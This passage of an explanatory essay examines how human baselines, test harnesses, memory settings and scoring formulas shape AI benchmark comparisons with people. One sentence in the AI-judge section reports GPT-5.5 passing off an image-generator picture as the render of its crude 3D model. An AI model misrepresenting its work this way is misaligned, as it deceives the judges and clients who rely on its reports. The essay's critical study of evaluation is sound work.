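GDPval counts ties in the model's favour, so a model that was equal to professionals would score above 50%. If it tied with them on 14% of tasks, for example, it would win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% in February was well above that, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The judges preferred the professional's work on the other 26% of tasks.

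On the Remote Labor Index, models remain far below professionals but are improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may be due to better test conditions, since each model had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

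Brand and Burnham suggested that models did worse on the Remote Labor Index partly because its projects take people longer. The July results cast doubt on this, as the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours.

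Brand and Burnham's other explanation, that models are weaker at visual and audio work than at text, fits these results better. GDPval contains mostly research and writing tasks. The Remote Labor Index includes only work whose product judges can inspect, which filled it with multimedia tasks and excluded some of the programming that models do well. The two benchmarks therefore resemble the two mixes in the worked example. But the mix may not explain the whole gap, because the judging also differs. A GDPval judge can prefer the better of two products even if neither is usable, whereas a Remote Labor Index judge has to decide whether a client would accept the AI's work.

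Replacing the human judges can change the result as much as changing the tasks. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human judges, then tried it on newer models. The AI judge gave Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than twice the score human judges gave it, and GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times the score from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model.

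Artificial Analysis (2026) also scores newer models on an adapted version of GDPval, using Elo, a rating system from chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra had just reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means that judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. So the choice of tasks can also change which of two models looks better. Brand and Burnham note that in February the adaptation compared models only with one another, so its scores could not show how the models compared with professionals.

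Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Both leave out conversations with clients and colleagues, which gives that work a weight of zero. GDPval's instructions also contain all the context needed for the task, whereas office workers often have to find it themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context, performance fell. If AI reached near-perfect scores, Brand and Burnham expect that people would delegate more tasks to it and spend more time checking the results, but that it would still not take over entire professions.

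Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a test of a whole job at Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. The agent has to deal with the unplanned problems that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out. But one café is a much smaller sample of the economy than 240 freelance projects, and success there would not show that the agent could run a law firm.

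## Which people set the human score

Even with a fixed set of tasks, the human score depends on who takes the test. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 reached the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4 came near the 90th percentile when compared with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many of them had failed the previous July, and they scored much lower than the usual candidates. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile overall and about the 48th on essays (Tech Brew, 2024). Among first-time candidates, it was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on essays, according to the abstract quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024).

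GPT-4's answers were the same each time, and the right comparison depends on what someone wants to know. Martínez suggested that first-time candidates were probably the most accurate comparison, but that anyone comparing GPT-4 with an actual lawyer should use the people who pass, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. That group sets a higher standard because it leaves out everyone who failed.

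### The average, the best and the group

People's scores on any test vary, so "human level" can mean the score of the average adult, the average expert or the best expert. It can also mean what a group achieves together, which may be more than any member achieves alone.

An average person's score and a group's combined score can be far apart even on the same tasks. In the first ARC-AGI benchmark, from 2019, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers attempted these puzzles. They averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. Ten workers tried each puzzle, and for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten succeeded. A machine that scored 80% would therefore do much better than the average worker but much worse than the group.

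Some simple arithmetic shows why groups do so well. Suppose that each person has a 40% chance of solving any given puzzle, that ten people try each one, and that a puzzle counts as solved if at least two of them succeed. The chance of that is

1 − 0.6¹⁰ − 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.95

The group would therefore solve about 95% of the puzzles, although its average member solves 40%. In practice the difference is usually smaller, because people tend to get stuck on the same puzzles.

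Voting also raises the human score. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of tests of natural-language understanding, examines how human scores were set for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. For some tasks, five workers answered each of 100 items, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. If each worker is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that scored 90% would then fall below "human performance" despite doing better than each of the five workers. The workers were also selected, since only those who scored at or above the median in a training round could take part.

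On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the human score comes from experts. When GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% against an expert baseline of 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, and its o1 model outscored them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* warned against concluding that o1 was more capable than someone with a PhD.

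Few people are expert in all three of the sciences that GPQA covers. If each expert answers questions only in their own subject, the human score combines the results of several specialists, and a biologist who took the whole test alone would probably score lower. A model that matches the combined score therefore has a wider range than almost any single scientist, although it may still know less physics than a good physicist.

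The human error rate that image classifiers beat on ImageNet came from a single annotator. One person's result can't show how much people differ, so it was unclear whether the classifiers did better than most people or only better than someone with that annotator's skill and patience.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize published unusually detailed human data for ARC-AGI-3. In April 2026 it described a study of 458 members of the public, who played the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They varied in age, education, income and occupation, but ARC Prize did not try to match them to a particular population. Each received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The organisers never mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing.

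Each person could attempt a game only once, because someone who had played it before could rely on memory instead of working out the rules. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers prompted players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Players could restart their current level but could not go back to earlier ones. The paper reports 486 participants, slightly more than the later announcement, and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

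ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people had independently completed every level on their first attempt. Designers reworked the games that fell short, and the final benchmark has 135 games. "100% solvable by humans" means that every game met this standard, not that anyone scored 100%. Nobody could have played all 135 games, since people got through about nine in a session.

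ARC Prize tested people because it wanted to measure the ability to generalise, which it thought people had and machines lacked, its representative explained in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. He said that other benchmarks use problems beyond PhD level, but he already knew that AI could do many things better than he could. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, makes a related argument in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. He says that if ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions or tools, a system with general intelligence should not need special help with it.

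Two successful players are good evidence that a game can be completed without special training, but much weaker evidence that most people can do it. In ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, the successes add up to 145 out of 342 plays, so players completed the whole game only 42% of the time. All ten players of one game completed it, but in two other games only 2 of 12 and 2 of 14 players did. Only six of the 25 games were completed by more than half of their players. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but leaving it out raises the overall figure only to 45%.

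The 42% can't be compared directly with an AI system's score, because the benchmark gives credit for completing part of a game. Many of the people who failed got a long way. In the game with two successes out of 14, another seven players completed seven or eight of the nine levels. It is also unclear how well the figure applies to the hidden games on which ARC Prize scores AI systems. The April paper described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, now describes the public games as harder than the set the foundation uses for leading models.

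The number of actions an AI system has to match also comes from a select group, since it is the median among people who completed the level. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, if four people complete a level, the third-fastest sets the standard. If ten people tried the level, that player did better than seven of them. On difficult levels, the "human parity" that ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra therefore meant matching successful players, a higher standard than the typical visitor to the testing centre would have set.

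In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the headline comparison of 100% for people with under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. momom2 objected that ARC Prize chose games people had solved and then defined the human baseline as 100%. The two percentages do measure different things, and the headline exaggerated the gap. But the gap was real, because a typical player would still have scored far above the best model at launch, which got 0.5%.

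The two-person rule can also let in games that very few people can solve. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes this point about the previous benchmark, which used a similar rule. If only 10% of people could solve a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two out of ten would succeed. With hundreds of candidates, some games this hard could pass by luck. The public table suggests this was not a widespread problem in ARC-AGI-3, because 23 of the 25 games had three or more successful players.

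### Effort and incentives

The human score also depends on how hard people try. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 407 people attempted grid puzzles in 90-minute sessions for a fixed fee plus $5 per correct answer. The researchers counted a puzzle as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds. The average person scored 66%, according to Scientific American, although the group together solved every puzzle in the benchmark.

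Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, object that this scheme rewarded people for skipping difficult puzzles, since someone with limited time and no penalty for giving up earns more by looking for easy ones. They conclude that the 66% describes performance on puzzles that looked easy, and that people would have done worse if they had been required to attempt every puzzle. However, the same incentive could have lowered the score, because people who skipped a puzzle after ten seconds might have solved it with more effort. The LessWrong post estimates an average of 53% or lower on the puzzles used for official AI scores, because about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it.

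ARC Prize changed some of this for ARC-AGI-3. An attempt had to include more than 30 actions, and the researchers excluded sessions in which people rushed through many games with little effort. The data is therefore a better guide to what people can do when they try, but it is less representative of what they actually do for $130. Because employees also get bored, an employer comparing a machine with existing staff may care more about what people actually do.

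Workers' pay also varies between benchmarks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that average pay for different groups of workers ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour among the SuperGLUE baselines. If the lowest-paid workers hurried and scored lower as a result, the models would look better by comparison.

### How many people are enough

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and it also includes trick questions. Its human baseline is 83.7%, the average score of nine people without specialist knowledge. The nine answered only some of its 213 questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Each answered 25, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit. That makes 225 answers in total, or about one per question.

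SimpleBench's makers used to state on its website that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have crossed this out. Tabbit lists September scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, just above the human average, and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra, just below it.

With nine people, such small differences mean little. The margin of error for an average, at the usual 95% level, is

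margin = t × s / √n

where n is the number of people, s is the standard deviation of their scores (a measure of how spread out they are), and t is a multiplier of about 2 for large groups and 2.3 for a group of nine. SimpleBench's website gives no standard deviation, so suppose that it is 10 percentage points. That is a cautious guess, because luck alone would produce a spread of about 7 points if everyone were equally able and answered 25 questions.

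| Number of people | Calculation | Margin of error | Range around 83.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.31 × 10 / 3 | ±7.7 points | 76.0% to 91.4% |
| 400 | 1.97 × 10 / 20 | ±1.0 point | 82.7% to 84.7% |

The range for nine people includes the scores of all three models. A different group of nine could easily have had an average below all three scores or above them all. With 400 people, a score of 86.6% would be clearly above the human average and a score of 81.9% clearly below it.

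The margins of error are wider when estimating the share of people who can do something. If half of a group of 400 solve a puzzle, the margin is about 5 percentage points. ARC-AGI-3 had 458 participants in total, but most of its public games had only about ten players each. If five out of ten players complete a game, the true share in the population they came from could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Averages over many games are much more reliable than the figure for any one game.

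A larger group reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to recruiting unusual people. ARC Prize's players all had to be able to visit a testing centre in San Francisco. If people who can do that are better at puzzles than most adults, testing 4,000 of them would give a very precise estimate, but one that is too high for adults in general. Romero and colleagues want to use the world's population as the reference to avoid this kind of recruitment error.

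### What test-makers should report

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault think test-makers should publish the full distribution of human scores and explain how they recruited the participants. If that is impractical, test-makers should report results for at least two people or groups at different levels and estimate where each falls in the distribution. They should also test people and models under similar conditions and report those conditions.

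An average human score gives little idea of how many people a model can beat, because it doesn't show how much people's scores vary. Suppose people average 70% on a test and a model scores 84%. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model beats about 98% of people when the standard deviation is 7 points, but only about 69% when it is 28 points.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, turns similar advice into a checklist. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human and AI tests or, if they have no human comparison, explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the whole standard,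 which covers more than human baselines. Developers included many of the details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

These details matter most when the human and AI scores are close. People were so clearly better than the first models at ARC-AGI-3 that a careful sample wasn't needed to show it. But on SimpleBench, a few points separate the models from the human average, so the choice of nine people could determine which scores higher.

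### Human-level and human-like

Even a perfect sample would only show how well people score, and a machine can match that score while giving very different answers. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call a system human-level if it is at least as accurate as people, and human-like if it shows similar patterns of answers, mistakes and uncertainty. A calculator is more accurate than people at arithmetic, but it isn't human-like, because it doesn't make human mistakes such as failing to carry a digit. Turing's imitation game tests for human-likeness, which is why the machine in his example gets a sum wrong.

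Ying and colleagues suspected that some benchmarks meant to test human-like thinking did not reflect what people think. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as moral judgement, irony and other people's beliefs. Each item had one official answer. They then asked 117 people recruited online to rate the possible answers from 0 to 100 and say how confident they were.

On average, people agreed with the benchmark's official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement ranged from 88% for simple ethical questions to 45% for judging whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would have produced 50%. The benchmark labeled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69.4 out of 100 on average.

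On these benchmarks, a model that answered just as people do would look mediocre, while one that always gave the official answer would score 100% and look superhuman. Yet the model with the perfect score would disagree with people more than half the time on the supportiveness task.

The study does not show that benchmark answers are generally wrong. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, and accept that copying human mistakes could be harmful in areas such as mathematical proof, where there is a correct answer. People may also disagree because a remark is ambiguous or because they are unsure what the question is asking. Without knowing who is talking about whose art, it's hard to say what would count as supportive.

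Ying and colleagues also object to replacing people's varied answers with the majority answer. In their example, some people confidently see the dress in a famous photograph as one pair of colours, and others confidently see it as another. A model that reported being unsure about the colours would match the average of everyone's answers but would not resemble the individuals, most of whom are certain. Researchers therefore need to compare whole distributions of answers and look at how individuals respond to find out whether a model is human-like.

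Some newer benchmarks compare models' answers with people's. *CogGym* (2026) converts psychology experiments from more than 30 laboratories into a common format, so that researchers can give the same experiment to people and to AI models. It scores a model's responses by how closely they match those of the human participants, not by whether they are correct. *SimBench* combines 20 datasets, on subjects from moral decisions to economic choices, and tests how well models can simulate the answers of different groups of people. The best models tested scored 40.8 out of 100. Larger models did better, but extra computation while answering did not help. By contrast, *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the first real progress on ARC puzzles to that kind of extra reasoning.

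## Whether people and AI systems take the same test

Even a well-chosen group of people may take a different test from the machine. Someone who knows the answer to an exam question can still get it wrong because the print is too small to read. Linguists and psychologists use "competence" for what a person knows or can do, and "performance" for what the person does on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers had neglected this distinction when comparing people with machines.

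Firestone's main subject was image recognition. Some image classifiers confidently identify random-looking static as familiar objects, whereas people just see static. Part of this difference comes from the answer options, because a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels that usually doesn't include "static". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose from the classifier's labels too, participants picked the classifier's answer more often than chance would predict.

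Anyone can use this distinction to explain away a failure, so the explanation needs testing. If small print caused the wrong answers, larger print should produce right ones. A developer who blames the test conditions for a model's low score should likewise be able to show that changing those conditions, without giving away any answers, raises the score.

### Conditions that can differ

Test conditions can differ between people and AI systems in instructions, practice examples, memory, tools, time, number of attempts, input format and cost. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to use exactly the same procedure for both, but several of these conditions still differ on ARC-AGI-3.

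| Condition | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No rules or goal | No rules or goal, but a prompt to win the game |
| Practice examples | An easy first level | The same |
| Memory | Their own | Depends on the harness |
| Tools | None | None by default |
| Time | 30 minutes per game | No more than five times the human number of actions on a level |
| Attempts | One per game | One run at each setting |
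| Input format | Coloured squares, with buttons and keys | A grid written out as text, with typed replies |
| Cost | About $130 per session, plus $5 per game solved | $17,332 to $48,090 for a full run by GPT-6 Astra |

Some of these differences matter little. The limit on actions stops a model only when it is already doing so badly that finishing the level would earn it less than 4% of the credit. Models can evidently read the screen as text, though this format looks like a bigger handicap than the limit on actions. Each screen has 4,096 cells, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* requires a model to click on a cell by typing two coordinates from 0 to 63. Even so, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models could solve some of the games in this format once someone had given them the right strategy.

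Astra's highest-scoring run cost $18,817 at list prices, or about $340 a game if it covered the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize had set aside for testing commercial models. ARC Prize paid people less than $20 a game, including the bonus. The benchmark score does not account for this difference, which would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between a person and an AI system for a job.

### What the model could remember

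Memory mattered most. A language model retains nothing between requests. For each move, the harness sends the model a block of text, and the model can use only that text and its training. The harness therefore controls how much information about earlier moves is available to the model.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what ARC Prize's official harness kept between moves in July. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. But OpenAI's models do most of their reasoning in private before they reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time without its earlier plans or insights. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. That limit leaves room for only about 42 screens, even at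 one character per cell.

OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" kept the model's private thinking from one move to the next, and "compaction" replaced a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

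This is good evidence that the test conditions had lowered the model's score, because neither setting contains any information about the games. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Even with better memory, Sol scored below the human average. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same scale. The change reduced the gap from about 35 percentage points to about 10.

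News coverage made the effect look larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Sol's official score of 7.8% and with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But official scores come from the hidden games and the 38.3% came from the public ones, so both comparisons changed the games as well as the harness. Sol's starting score on the public games was 13.3%, which is the like-for-like comparison.

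### The same models on two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups that differed mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, every company's models get the same minimal interface and keep only their own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features compacted long conversations and preserved the model's private reasoning in a form ARC Prize could not read.

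Later models show a similar gap. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), but it scored 70.3% on the Standard harness. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives both scores, along with those for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
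|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Developers can also set how much a model reasons before it replies. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6% at the same settings. The setting probably mattered less with the adapter because extra reasoning helped Astra reconstruct what it had forgotten, and it had much less to reconstruct when the adapter kept its memory intact.

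Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter when reasoning was switched off. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit presumably came from how the adapter handled the game's history.

The title of Constantin's article goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory feature in July and scored 38.3%, while Astra scored 99.9%. Sol played the public games, which the ARC Prize Foundation now considers harder, but the foundation expects scores on the two sets to fall within 15 points of each other, so the different games are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points. Astra needed both a better memory and the ability to use it.

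Constantin has a stronger case against the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which spread after the launch. Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which was still a very large improvement.

The harness can also change which company's model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 was narrowly ahead among the higher scores that ARC Prize listed in November.

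### Whether memory is part of the ability

One argument that the adapter is fairer is that people keep their memories between moves. A
player who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few notes would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, but that wouldn't show that the player was bad at exploring or planning. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness tested them under conditions they weren't trained for.

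ARC Prize originally justified a minimal harness with Chollet's point that a general intelligence should not need special help. Its researchers wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the engineers who built software around it. To show how far such software could go, they released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, so its score does not measure the model's intelligence.

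ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested them on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. One harness, built at Duke, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success with a specially engineered harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

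The BP35 result supports that conclusion, but TR87 fits it less well, because it was not one of the three games that ARC Prize says the researchers worked from. The harness seems to have helped enormously with one game it was not built for and not at all with another. Two games are too few to show which outcome was more typical, but they do show that a score on a few games can hide how much of the strategy came from the harness.

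A harness that supplies strategies also differs from one that preserves the model's own thoughts. Chollet made this distinction in a reply to OpenAI that The Decoder quotes. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he considered tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

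By this rule, OpenAI's two settings are acceptable. A result for Claude Opus 5 using Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, is harder to judge. The toolkit's developers say that their harness raised the model's score to 99.95%, compared with its official 30.16%, and that they used the toolkit they already offered. They presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private. Whether the harness was general depends on how much they adjusted it after seeing those games.

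The boundary between a model and its harness also changes over time. ARC Prize notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step, began as a technique that outsiders applied to existing models. OpenAI later built it into o1. If a company built compaction into its next model, compaction would count as part of the model under the Standard harness, even though the whole system would be no more capable.

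The Standard harness still measures something, because models' scores on it have risen from under 1% in March to 81.2%. To do well, a model has to decide what it will need later and write it down clearly enough to use. If "learning an unfamiliar game" includes managing one's own memory, 70.3% is a reasonable score for GPT-6.2 Astra. If it means only working out rules and planning, the lost memory is an obstacle, and the adapter gives the better estimate. The adapter is probably closer to the human test, since the people who set the baseline did not have to write anything down to remember it.

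But a machine's memory can be better than a person's. Faisal describes a prize-winning method by Alexis Fox and co-authors that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search the record with code. Players at ARC Prize's testing centre had no such record. If a model had beaten them with this method, it would have shown that it could master the game, but not that it could do so with a memory as limited as a person's.

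### When people had more help

In an earlier case from language research, by contrast, people received help that the models lacked. The case concerned nested sentences, such as "The dogs that the girl near the trees feeds are hungry." To choose "are" over "is", a reader has to remember the subject, "dogs", while reading the clause about the girl. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that language models handled the hardest structures of this kind less reliably than people did.

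Andrew Lampinen re-examined the comparison between people and language models in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). The people had received instructions and training before the test. The models were given only the beginning of a sentence, without instructions or training, and the researchers checked which verb form the models gave a higher probability.

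Lampinen put a short prompt with some example sentences before the test items, which gave the models much less guidance than people had received. With this prompt, DeepMind's Chinchilla model did better than people had, and it also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment. When Lampinen reanalysed the human data, it appeared that people might have done no better than chance on the difficult structures when they first saw them.

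A few example sentences are enough to signal what kind of text is coming but too few to teach a system English grammar, so teaching the model the rule it was supposed to have learned already is probably not the main reason they helped. A person in a laboratory knows that they are taking a test and that the odd sentences are deliberate. A language model has learned from all kinds of writing, including careless writing in which the verb often agrees with the nearest noun, and without a prompt it has no indication that the grammar matters this time.

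The original result accurately described performance in those conditions, but it did not show that people could process nested grammar and language models could not.

### Whether identical treatment is fair

Burnell and colleagues propose that people should do the tasks under the same conditions as the AI systems, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. This is a sensible default, and following it would have revealed the problem in the grammar experiments before anyone drew conclusions from them.

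But applying the rule literally can make a test unfair. Using an identical format for ARC-AGI-3 would mean showing people thousands of numbers instead of coloured squares. They would surely do worse, for reasons unrelated to exploring or planning. Testers can't make memory identical at all, because they can't delete a person's thoughts after each move.

People and AI systems can understand identical instructions differently. The models Lampinen tested needed examples to learn what people could infer from being in a laboratory. Giving neither group examples would have treated them equally but left the people with a better idea of the task.

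Firestone's alternative is a "species-fair" comparison. A tester can restrict the machine in the way people are restricted, restrict people in the way the machine is, or give each a version of the task that suits it. A developer could use the last option to justify almost any favourable set-up. The Duke harness suited Opus 4.6 very well on TR87. A tester who treats the two sides differently therefore needs to show that the difference removes an obstacle without supplying part of the ability being tested. If the test is about planning, preserving a model's own reasoning meets this standard, but giving it a list of useful strategies does not.

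Deciding whether to allow tools is harder, because a tool that is only an aid in one test can supply the answer in another. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a test is meant to measure memory for historical events, but the AI system can search the internet. Giving people a search engine as well would make the conditions equal, but the test would then compare how well people and the system search. Taking search away from both would also make the conditions equal, and the test would measure memory as intended.

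Testers may not even be able to take a model's tools away. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company's model could be using tools behind the interface, where testers can't see them. Burnell and colleagues expect that separating a model from its other components will become increasingly impractical, so they recommend testing the whole system, including anything built into it. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

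When a test is meant to inform a decision about work, people and AI systems can use different tools. An accountant uses a spreadsheet, and an AI system uses whatever its developer has connected to it. An employer choosing between them should test each with its usual tools. Making the accountant use the AI system's tools would treat both equally, but the employer would not learn how either would do the job.

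## How performance is turned into a human-relative score

A human-relative score combines the test results of people and an AI system into a number, such as "150% of human performance" or "90th percentile". The same results can put the AI above or below people, depending on the formula.

### Percentages of human performance

One widely used formula comes from research on Atari video games, where a good score might be 30 points in one game and 30,000 in another. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind described in *Nature* a program called DQN that learned to play 49 of these games. To put the games on one scale, the researchers calculated

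human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

where "agent" is the program's average score, "random" is the average from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the average of a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. Without the subtraction, a program could get credit for points that anyone would earn by mashing the buttons.

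In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN therefore beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, which gives DQN a human-normalised score of 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. The figure is so high partly because the tester's margin was small. It doesn't mean that DQN was 13 times as skilled as the tester. Bricks at the top of the wall are worth seven times as much as those at the bottom, so a player can double its points without hitting twice as many bricks.

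In 2019 Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde proposed comparing programs with human world records instead of the tester's scores, and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate. The record for Breakout is 864 points. Measured against that record, DQN gets 399.5 / 862.3, or 46%, although the same games are far above human level when measured against the tester's score.

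The change of baseline mattered for many games besides Breakout. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual set. Two years later, Jiajun Fan and Changnan Xiao reported a program with an average human-normalised score of more than 9,600%, but it beat the world record in only 22 games. A world record is a strange definition of human level, since almost nobody can match it, but a tester with two hours' practice can't show what people are capable of either.

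Averaging over games causes a separate problem. Suppose a program gets 50% on five games and 1,000% on a sixth. Its mean is (5 × 50 + 1,000) / 6, or about 208%, so someone could call it twice as good as people, although it is half as good in five of the six games. The median is 50%, which describes this program better. But the median would still be 50% if the program's score dropped to 0% on two of those five games. Publishing the score for each game avoids both problems.

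### Percentiles

A percentile is the share of a group that a test-taker beats. It depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change it. But it doesn't show how far apart the scores are.

In the earlier example, human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 7 points. A model that improves from 70% to 77% moves from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Another seven points takes it to about the 98th, and seven more to the 99.9th. Each improvement adds the same number of correct answers, but the first moves the model past a third of the population and the last past about 2%, so progress measured by percentile seems to have nearly stopped.

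A percentile can't show progress beyond the best person tested. If 100 people take a test, a model that narrowly beats the best of them and one that answers every question correctly both rank above 100% of the group. Testers could separate the two by assuming that the bell curve continues beyond the people they tested, but they would be relying on the assumed curve and not on anyone's performance. Romero and colleagues instead use levels, which can still distinguish between very rare abilities.

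### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR uses people to measure the difficulty of each task, then measures how difficult a task a model can do, rather than ranking models against people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting score, called a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model would have a 50% chance of completing. It is not how long the model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

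METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time them, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people attempt a task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR couldn't get usable times this way for 29% of tasks and instead used a value supplied by an expert.

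Next, each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

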